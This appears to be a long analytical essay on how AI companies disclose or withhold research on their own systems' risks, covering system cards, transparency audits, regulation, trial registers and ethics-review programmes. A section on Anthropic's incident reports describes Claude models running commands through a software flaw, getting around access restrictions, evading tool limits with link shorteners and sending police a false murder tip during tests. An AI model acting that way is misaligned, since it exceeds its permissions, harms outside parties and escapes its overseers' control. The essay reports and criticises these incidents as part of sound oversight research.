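Sometimes a company has a good reason to keep a finding private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the affected algorithms or explain the companies' methods. The companies had told the US government before the announcement.

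Fear of helping attackers is a convincing explanation for the secrecy. Banks, governments and websites can't all replace their cryptography at once, so a full paper could help criminals before most targets could protect themselves. The secrecy prevents most cryptographers from checking the work, but The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

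The companies also benefited from the announcement, which advertised the power of their models without revealing how they had done it. The flaws are in other people's cryptography, so publishing them would have shown what the next models can do, but it would not have been a study of a chatbot's failures.

By long-established practice in computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker, gives it a fixed time to respond, often 90 days, and then publishes. The deadline prevents the maker from delaying publication forever. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities followed this practice in 2023, after they found a simple way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data. They told OpenAI in August and published in November.

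In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe doubted that AI researchers could copy the custom of disclosing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the maker can send every user a fix. Many misuses of AI have no such fix. If someone publishes a better way to generate fake news, for example, no update can make people less likely to believe it.

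OpenAI had tried a gradual release the year before. In February 2019 it described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics accused it of seeking publicity and of preventing other scientists from checking its results. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare, but we can't determine which from one case without a comparison.

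Safety became a less convincing reason as AI became a bigger business. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change. A company that gives both reasons can defend almost any omission, and only insiders know how much each reason mattered.

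Who else sees the withheld material is one clue to a company's motive. A company worried about attackers should tell the people who can repair the flaw, as Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, but it would have less reason to tell anyone if it were worried about embarrassment.

How much a company withholds is another clue to whether it is worried about misuse. OpenAI held back the GPT-2 model in 2019 but discussed its dangers openly, since an attacker needs the tool or the instructions and gains little from a general warning. Much of the research on the risks of a company's own systems doesn't involve an attacker. For example, publishing how often an X-ray program missed pneumonia would put a hospital's patients in no more danger. Fear of misuse can therefore justify some silence about hacking, weapons and ways around safeguards, but hardly any about bias, wrong diagnoses or unhealthy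 dependence on chatbots.

### How often it happens

These cases show that AI companies can stop, delay and alter research on risk, and that some have done so. We cannot tell from them how often this happens, since we know about each case only because the company failed to keep it secret or had allowed an outsider to mention it.

| Method | What outsiders normally see | How the reported case became public |
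|---|---|---|
| Discouraging a study before it starts | Nothing | Leaked messages about Google's sensitive topics |
| Changing a paper's wording | An ordinary paper | Google drafts and staff accounts that reached Reuters |
| Delaying or refusing a paper | A late paper or none | DeepMind researchers who spoke anonymously |
| Banning criticism by former staff | Nothing | OpenAI documents and an employee who refused to sign |
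| Redacting an outside report | A gap, if the evaluator may mention it | METR's right to disclose redactions |
| Dismissing a researcher | An unexplained departure | The OpenAI researchers' public letter |

The reported cases are mostly ones where suppression failed. When it works, the paper never appears and its authors keep quiet, so neither journalists nor bibliometric researchers can count it. The reported cases also come mainly from Google and OpenAI, which many journalists cover and which employ well-known researchers who can find other jobs. A small company that blocked a similar paper would probably never make the news.

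Reuters found at least three papers that Google tried to soften, equal to about 1.5% of the roughly 200 papers on responsible AI that Google published in a year. The true share could be several times higher, because Reuters may have missed some cases and the 200 exclude papers that Google refused and studies that researchers dropped after talking to its lawyers. Nothing in the reports sets an upper limit.

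The reported cases could also make suppression look more common than it is. A company that approves a critical paper without argument seldom makes the news. Researchers whose papers were rejected for poor quality may sincerely believe the company was hiding something, and routine edits can look like suppression when they leak.

Nor can company review explain the shortage of own-system risk research from universities, or from company staff who never propose a study.

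Companies have records that could settle whether they suppress research on the risks of their own products. Without revealing secrets, each could publish how many papers its reviewers approved, changed, delayed and refused every year, with separate figures for papers on those risks. If reviewers treated those papers much like the rest, suppression would be a poor explanation for their scarcity, unless researchers had already learned which studies not to propose.

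## What companies disclose outside research papers

AI companies write a great deal about the risks of their own systems, but mostly in documents they publish themselves. Counts of research papers leave out nearly all of this writing, which partly explains why the companies seem silent. How much it explains depends on what the documents contain and whether anyone outside the company checks them.

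### Four kinds of document

| Document | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model, at release | The company, sometimes with testers it invites |
| Safety framework | The dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous | The company, and in California the attorney general |
| Risk report | An argument that a particular danger from the company's models is low | The company, sometimes with an outside reviewer |
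| Securities filing | The company's accounts and the main risks to its business | Auditors (accounts only), the regulator, and investors who sue |

A risk report can be narrow. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people deliberately cause with a model, or lesser faults such as flattery.

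Securities filings carry the most legal weight. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Microsoft warned in its 2018 annual report that AI algorithms could be flawed and their data biased. But these rules protect investors rather than users, so a company need not mention a harm that is unlikely to cost it money. Lawyers also have good reason to keep the warnings broad, since that way they cover more of what might go wrong.

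Nobody outside the company can reject a system card the way conference reviewers can reject a paper. An outside evaluator such as METR can at most publish its disagreement, and only if the company has given it access and the right to publish.

### One system card, as a reviewer might read it

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. In a summary for general readers, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports that Astra handles harmful requests, such as those for help planning violence or committing fraud, more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. Some of the test requests came from real use and others from people OpenAI had asked to attack the model.

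OpenAI describes those requests as challenging, but a peer reviewer would ask how it chose them and whether they were challenging for all models or only for earlier ones. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each mishandles a random 5% of requests. If the company tests both on 100 requests that the old model got wrong, the old model fails all 100 and the new one fails about five, so the new model looks twenty times safer even though it is no safer.

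The reviewer would also ask how often Astra still fails. Knowing that Astra is safer than Sol helps a customer who already uses Sol, but a school deciding whether to let children use a chatbot needs the failure rate and some idea of what kinds of failures occur.

A model that has practised on examples similar to a test may do well on it without being reliable elsewhere. The first version of OpenAI's card did not make clear whether the tests resembled the training. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI explained in an update which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also explained how its "honeypot" test, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave, was related to the training and to the Hugging Face break-in.

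OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations at the same time. It wrote that seeing no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the gaps in monitoring. Unlike the authors Smith and colleagues interviewed, OpenAI didn't have to worry about reviewers, and it could correct the card within a week.

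However, a document issued at release cannot report whom the product later harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its contents as tests run before deployment. A company could keep adding results from real use, but when Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, it mostly corrected small errors, such as figures that named Mythos instead of Fable.

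Anthropic sells some models in two versions. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous uses of biology and hacking. To interpret a test score, a reader has to know which version it came from.

Cards can also depend on earlier cards. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 refers to its finding that Fable 5, which is more capable overall, posed very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment could carry over to Opus 5. Academic papers also build on earlier papers, but often ones by other groups.

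### Anthropic's reports on its own incidents

Anthropic has also begun to publish more reports on particular failures. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies.

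In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a site that collects information about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police, posing as someone who might know about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

Philadelphia police learned only from Anthropic that its Claude AI had sent them a false murder tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

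The delay was closer to three months, and most of it passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Claude sent it on 18 July. By Anthropic's account, the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, told the police nine days after that, and published its report two days later. A company trying to hide an embarrassment would normally delay after discovering it, so this case is better evidence of poor monitoring than of secrecy, although only Anthropic can confirm when it first knew.

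Anthropic's wording affects who seems to be at fault. The company describes most of the behaviour in the report as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That hardly describes the false tip. Anthropic's own test had sent a model to random live websites with instructions to do things there, and a paper by outsiders might have focused on the test rather than the model. Anthropic did shut down that process and suspend internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

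Anthropic also judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that nobody had breached their systems but did not agree that the matter was minor. Anthropic's judgement of the other cases is hard to check because it withheld the organisations' names and some of the details. It said, plausibly, that the organisations had asked for this and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

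Preparing records for an outside evaluator can lead a company to improve its own account. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to give the evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set it had missed and a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated filter checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude to review.

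This second search found no further incident as serious as the four. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after reporting that result. The discovery doesn't contradict the result, since Anthropic considers the tip much less serious, but readers in September could easily have believed that there was nothing more to find. The search also depended on Claude to detect misconduct by Claude, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both the misconduct and its detection.

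These reports come close to the research that is scarce in journals and at conferences, in which companies study the risks of their own systems. Anthropic looked for failures, found some and published them within weeks, without a lawsuit or leak. OpenAI likewise disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. But Anthropic's reports cover tests and internal use, not what happens to customers who follow Claude's advice. Those affected were mostly organisations that a model reached by accident.

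### Scoring what companies disclose

The best-known audit of these disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can build many products on. The Index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each kind of information it discloses, from how it built the model to how customers use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54.

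| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

All eight companies that took part in both of the first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index improved their scores, but the average fell by 17 points in the 2025 edition. At least part of this fall, which gave Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* its title, came from changes to the Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers added new questions in 2025 and made several old ones harder. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. We would need scores for the same companies on the same questions to know how much less they were disclosing.

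How the researchers collect information may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that prepared their own reports in 2025, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that prepares its own report can cite a disclosure an outsider would overlook, or disclose something new to raise its score.

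IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that secrecy is avoidable. The other 12 companies average between 36 and 37. The researchers conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much a company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. But incentives differ between companies. IBM sells largely to businesses, which may insist on documentation before they buy, while few people read a system card before they try a chatbot.

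The 13 companies disclosed almost nothing about the effects of their models on society or the environment, even in their own documents. Slow conferences and unreceptive reviewers therefore can't be the only reason companies publish few papers on released products. The Index measures only disclosure, so a careful company that says little can score lower than one that fully describes a dangerous model.

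*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026), a much broader audit, examined what 2,972 companies in 11 sectors had made public. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it. About 44% announced an AI strategy, and 40% reported that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Only 13% said they followed a formal AI governance framework, and about 12% had a policy to make sure a person oversees AI systems.

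Seventy-two percent of the companies reported no assessment of AI's impact of any kind. Few of the rest reported assessing its effect on human rights. A company may carry out an assessment without publishing it, but the pattern resembles the gap between policy and practice that Ali and colleagues found. Companies disclose plans and committees more readily than evidence that either has had any effect.

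Few companies publish even statements of principle, which take little effort to write. Ahmed and Jia found 125 sets of responsible AI principles that companies had published from 2018 to 2022, about one for every 70 firms they studied. The sets were very similar, which suggests that companies were meeting a common expectation more than thinking about their own products.

Part of Ahmed and Jia's evidence that AI scientists helped create this expectation comes from hiring. For each one-unit increase in their measure of job advertisements for AI researchers, a firm's odds of having principles were 22% higher. Because so few firms have principles, this would raise the share only modestly, from 1.4% to about 1.7%. The link was strongest for deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI, where scientists were hardest to find. The odds were also 28% higher for each unit of collaboration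 with university researchers, and 19% higher where a firm's scientists had trained in departments that were strong in responsible AI.

Ahmed and Jia also looked at patents, to test whether any firm working on AI comes to see the need for principles. Firms with more AI research were more likely to have principles, but firms with more AI patents were not. This makes their explanation, that scientists demand principles, more convincing, since inventors are less known for doing so. The link is still a correlation. Large firms might do more of everything, including research, hiring and publishing principles, and a firm that cares about responsibility may also like to hire researchers.

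A company's AI principles can cost it money. In 2018, after employees had protested against an earlier military project, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, saying the work might conflict with its new AI principles. A scientist who insists on principles before taking a job gets a promise about the company's future conduct, but none of the evidence suggests that scientists bargain for the right to publish what goes wrong.

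### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these voluntary documents mandatory. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk.

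Developers must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers events such as a death after a company loses control of a model, but probably not a false tip to the police. The public won't see the incident reports, only anonymous summaries that the state will publish starting in 2027.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the authorities or their own managers about a serious danger to the public, or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law would have limited the agreements that OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign if the signers had still been employees. But it does not give anyone a right to take the same evidence to a newspaper or publish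 it in a paper.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Under the code's safety chapter, makers of the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators too. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and not to retaliate against workers who give information to the authorities. The public gets at most summaries of the frameworks and model reports.

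According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The companies will choose their own auditors, as they do for financial audits, and must do so before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

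It is too early to measure how these rules affect what companies reveal, and the largest developers were already publishing system cards and frameworks before SB 53. The rules should make it harder for them to stop. They also weaken the competitive pressure against disclosure, because a company loses less by admitting a danger when its rivals must do so too. But SB 53 is about catastrophes and the EU's code mostly concerns risks on a similar scale, so neither requires a developer to publish, for example, how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

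### What a register would reveal

These laws require companies to report their results, but outsiders still can't tell which results are missing. Medicine had the same problem. A drug company could test a drug several times and publish only the trials that went well, so a doctor reading the journals wouldn't know about the rest.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured the effect in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Companies that want approval for a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration and submit the results, so the agency's files served as a complete list of trials. The researchers searched the journals for each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

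| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor could find 51 published trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Unpublished trials explain part of the difference, but 11 trials were published with better results than the FDA had found in the data. Overall, the drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

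The study could not establish who was responsible for the missing papers. Companies may have withheld them, authors may never have written them, or journals may have rejected them. Much the same explanations are possible for AI. But with a complete list, the researchers could measure the gap without knowing its cause.

Since 2000, many researchers have also had to register a trial publicly before it begins and name the main result they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American trials of heart disease treatments published before and after 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones (8%). All 25 later trials were registered.

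Registration probably explains some of this fall, because researchers who have named one main result in advance can't later choose whichever result looks best. But ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. All the trials had government funding, and those with additional money from industry were no more likely to report a benefit. If the early results were too favourable, commercial interest was apparently not the only reason, and university researchers may need a register as much as companies do.

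Tests of AI models have no comparable register. A developer can test dozens of versions of a model, change the tests along the way and report only the final round. An honest developer might do the same, since the purpose of testing is to find and fix faults. OpenAI was late to explain which tests it had built after training. A register would record that kind of information, with a date, before anyone knew the results.

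Some existing schemes cover part of the problem. A hospital that ran a trial of the X-ray program on patients could enter the trial in the same public register as a drug trial. The EU's AI Act requires developers to register some tests of high-risk systems in real conditions, but only officials can see those entries unless the developer agrees to publish them. A 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, invited researchers to submit their plans for review before they ran the experiments. None of these schemes would give the public a list of the safety tests a company runs on a new chatbot.

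Such a list would be harder to build for AI than for medicine. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, while developers may change a model every few days and run thousands of automated tests. Publishing the questions in advance could spoil a test, because they might end up in a model's training data. A developer could instead file its plans with a regulator, which would open them when the model came out. The regulator would also have to decide which tests were important enough to register, or the useful entries would be lost among routine ones.

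Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, either. Only about 41% of the trials that DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked had reported their results by the legal deadline (*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). They could calculate that figure and identify the late sponsors because the trials were in the register.

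## Programmes that bring ethics and social science into research

A register can record what builders test, but it can't make them look for harm. Several programmes try to get researchers to look for it by giving them time, help or an obligation. If builders are indifferent to harm, these programmes should make little difference, so the results are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether builders are indifferent. However, most of the programmes had no comparison group, and some of the best documented were in biology and nanotechnology rather than AI.

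### A social scientist in the laboratory

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) during 33 months in a laboratory. In STIR, a social scientist or philosopher joins a research group, ideally for 12 weeks, and regularly talks with its members about the decisions they are making. The visitor starts from whatever the researchers are working on rather than from a list of ethical topics.

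The conversations follow a protocol that divides each decision into four parts. Slides from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State, define the parts and give the question behind them, "Can decisions be otherwise?" *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes a doctoral student who wanted to put a gene from another species into a microbe.

| Part | What it covers | The student's decision |
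|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | How the researcher frames the problem | The microbe needed a gene from another species |
| Considerations | What limits or helps the researcher | How well the gene would work, whether the DNA was available, how novel the result would be |
| Alternatives | The options the researcher sees | A human gene or a mouse gene |
| Outcome | What the researcher does | He chose the mouse gene |

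The student had discussed only technical considerations with his supervisors, but he told Schuurbiers that the mouse gene also felt "safer". Schuurbiers asked why that mattered, since a gene is a sequence that a laboratory can reproduce. The student said it was partly a question of image, but that using the human gene would also put "a piece of human in a micro-organism". He would have minded less if someone had synthesised the DNA from the human sequence. They then discussed public concern over genetic engineering and whether a gene is just a string of chemical letters.

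The student had already chosen the mouse gene, so this conversation didn't change the decision. But it brought out a moral concern that his supervisors had not heard and that he would probably have left out of a paper. He later said he had thought about it subconsciously but never carefully. Researchers who publish nothing about ethics may therefore have concerns that nobody has asked them about.

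### What changed in the laboratories

Some conversations changed what researchers did. Schuurbiers told one group that it was careless with safety rules, and after a heated debate several members started wearing lab coats again. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) describes other cases. A researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He got useful results after switching from the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, an idea that came up while he was using the protocol. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

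In another laboratory, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't settle the question, and he said the discussion might have been a "waste of time".

Only the last of these changes concerned harm the research might do to people outside the laboratory. Fisher also counts efficiency gains as benefits, such as cutting nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. STIR could therefore change how a laboratory works without increasing its attention to society.

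Fisher's final report to the US National Science Foundation covers 30 STIR studies in 13 countries. The visitors could decide how much to use the protocol. The counts below come from his percentages.

| Use of the protocol | Studies | Researchers discussed values or society more | Researchers adjusted their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or occasional | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| All studies | 30 | 25 | 20 |

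All 11 studies that used the protocol frequently recorded adjustments, but this doesn't show that the protocol caused them, because nobody assigned it at random. Visitors can use it more often in a friendly laboratory, which may also be more willing to change. The visitors also recorded the results of their own visits. Schuurbiers compared four students he talked with regularly to four he interviewed only at the beginning and end, but eight people are too few to measure an effect.

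A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director told the STIR team that only some of the changes had lasted. The director thought changes lasted only if they were connected with what motivated the student's own research. This fits the incentive explanation. A visitor can get people to discuss a risk, but they may stop after the visitor leaves if the subject doesn't help their work.

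None of these accounts includes a count of papers on risk before and after a visit, but the visits did lead to some joint writing. Two laboratories invited their visitors to co-author papers, and Fisher published a letter in *Nature* with three laboratory directors. The researcher who had complained about wasted time began writing an opinion piece with his visitor, arguing that discussions like theirs can reveal problems for policymakers. The piece comes close to research on the risks of one's own system, because it grew out of a possible hazard in his own laboratory. Unlike most engineers, he also had a co-author who was used to writing about such subjects.

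### The same method in a company

*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) reports a trial of Fisher's method at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. Flipse interviewed five microbiologists 12 times each between October 2009 and February 2010. The original protocol covered the technical and social sides of a decision. The team added an economic side because they thought a company's decisions could not be understood without it.

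By the end, the five researchers were more aware of the social and ethical aspects of their work, and all of them considered thinking about them part of their job. That 12 conversations were enough to produce this answer suggests that disciplinary identity is not fixed. But DSM had picked the five, who could have refused to take part, and they gave their answers to the person who had spent months discussing ethics with them.

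Flipse and colleagues also had to sign a confidentiality agreement that protected technical details and the participants' identities. They could publish only a general description of the project, which was to make a renewable substitute for a petrochemical. A company can evidently let its researchers think harder about consequences while still limiting what they publish about a particular product. If so, more concern among staff would improve decisions inside the company but would lead to few additional papers.

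Flipse and colleagues suggest that companies include social and ethical aspects in the performance indicators they use to judge innovation projects, so that staff would have a reason to keep considering them after the visiting researcher leaves. Like DSM, the US nanomaterials company that Phelps and Fisher (2011) studied in *Legislating the Laboratory?* admitted such a researcher. A 2003 US law calls for nanotechnology to develop both rapidly and responsibly.

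### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) requires AI researchers to discuss their project's risks with a panel before they can receive grants from participating programmes. The panel considers the effects on society that institutional review boards have to leave out.

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* sets out a process that begins with a short statement attached to the grant application. Researchers describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design will reduce them. The funder first judges scientific merit and sends only the proposals it wants to support to a review panel. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then either clears the proposal or asks for a reply. Researchers answer in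 writing, sometimes after a meeting, and can add specific commitments. Finally, the panel makes its recommendation and the funder releases the money.

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals to a Stanford AI institute. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once, but eventually supported all 41. Panel members raised new issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, so the researchers had not thought of everything beforehand.

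Of the 26 researchers with small grants who answered a survey, 15 (58%) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project, five of them only "somewhat". With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

Interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made. One of them was considering making privacy the main question of a project on buildings that sense how people feel. Six more expected the review to affect projects that had barely begun, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

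One engineer said the team responded to the requirement by spending two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they didn't want the panel to find an obvious harm they had missed. Most researchers who wrote impact statements for conferences spent less time than that, and did so after the research was finished. The team was evidently able to do this work, but needed a deadline and an expert audience to do it.

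Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what researchers thought or did before the review. The survey respondents may also have been unusually keen on ethics, since 12 of the 35 project teams didn't answer and a few researchers had applied for the grants because of the review. Still, every respondent was willing to go through the process again, about 18 voluntarily and eight only if they had to. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

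The review has continued, and Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the organisers had considered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the risk of worsening inequality in 60%. Failures of the AI tool itself came up in 34%, and mistakes by its users in 23%. Builders are better placed to measure their own tool's failures than to predict who will misuse it, so this kind of review may not focus on the faults they know best.

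The organisers wrote that the process could have a lasting effect on how researchers work, but they gave no measurements and did not count papers on risk. Two cases suggest that the review can affect what people publish. In one, a team developing a sensor to detect stress at work promised that every paper from the project would explain its privacy protections and why they mattered. This would spread a good practice, but a paper can describe a safeguard without reporting whether it failed.

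In the other case, a team building a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. Stanford HAI cites a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the dangers of machine learning in designing chemicals. If the article came out of this project, as the citation suggests, the review helped produce at least one published warning from builders about their own kind of system.

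Stanford should be able to find out how common this is. Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, still requires a one-page ESR statement, and grant holders must list their publications in a final report. Someone could compare papers from reviewed projects with those from grants that predate the review, and check how many authors reported on the risks they had named in their statements. For a better comparison, another funder would have to introduce the review for a random half of its grants.

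### British and European funders

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder in Britain, adopted a framework for responsible innovation in 2013. Under it, EPSRC asks researchers to anticipate the possible consequences of their work, reflect on its purposes and assumptions, engage with the public and other interested people, and act on what they learn. These four steps are often abbreviated to AREA.

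The ideas behind the framework had already been tried, with difficulty, in SPICE, a climate engineering project. Its researchers planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon, to test equipment that might one day spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In 2011 a panel decided that they had met two of five conditions and needed to do more on the others, including finding out what the public thought. EPSRC postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application by some of those involved. SPICE shows that a funder's review can help stop an experiment, at least when it is conspicuous and the funder is prepared to wait.

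The European Union made responsible research a theme of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. Novitzky and colleagues evaluated the programme in *Science* in 2020 and found that it had not consistently included elements such as ethics and public engagement. Encouraging responsible research across so many subjects had evidently not made it routine.

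Ethics checks on individual Horizon 2020 grants were more systematic. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how every applicant completed a checklist. Two or more outside experts then screened many of the proposals in line for funding, and the most serious cases received a fuller assessment. The European Research Council can also write researchers' promises into the grant contract when a project raises complex issues, according to Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*. A funder can enforce such a promise more easily than a general commitment to reflect. But a promise to protect people's data, for example, doesn't oblige anyone to publish what later goes wrong.

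The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, went further by employing philosophers and social scientists throughout. Its scientists built computer models of the brain and brain-inspired computers. Their colleagues in ethics studied possible futures, consulted the public and published formal opinions on subjects such as privacy and the military use of neuroscience.

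The project therefore produced writing about the risks of its own field. But the specialists in ethics wrote most of it, so it is better evidence that a funder can pay for such work than that builders will take it up. Much of the published assessment comes from people who worked in the programme, who knew it well but had reasons to want it to succeed.

Two newer British programmes focus on AI. BRAID, which the University of Edinburgh has led since 2022, brings the arts and humanities into responsible AI and has placed researchers with outside organisations, including technology companies. Responsible AI UK, led from the University of Southampton, started in 2023 with £31 million. There seems to be no independent evaluation of whether either programme has changed what AI builders study or publish.

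To test whether the two programmes change what AI builders publish, a useful evaluation would look at engineers who worked with a BRAID researcher but had no grant for ethics, and compare their later papers with those of similar engineers who had not worked with one. Counting the programmes' own papers would not answer the question, because the programmes pay people to study responsible AI and would be expected to produce more papers on it.

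### Tools that suggest possible harms

Software that prompts builders to consider possible harms costs much less than a visitor or a panel. Researchers at Google and Georgia Tech presented one such tool, Farsight, in 2024. While a person writes the instructions for an application based on a language model, Farsight displays news stories about similar systems that caused trouble. It then uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might hurt them. The person can edit these suggestions.

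The team tested Farsight with 42 people experienced in making such prototypes. Some used the full tool, while others used a simpler version or a written guide to thinking about harms. After using Farsight, people were better at identifying possible harms without help, and they found it more useful than existing resources. They also thought more about a product's users and about effects that were not immediate. Since some of the comparison group had a guide, the benefit was probably not due only to being prompted to think about harm.

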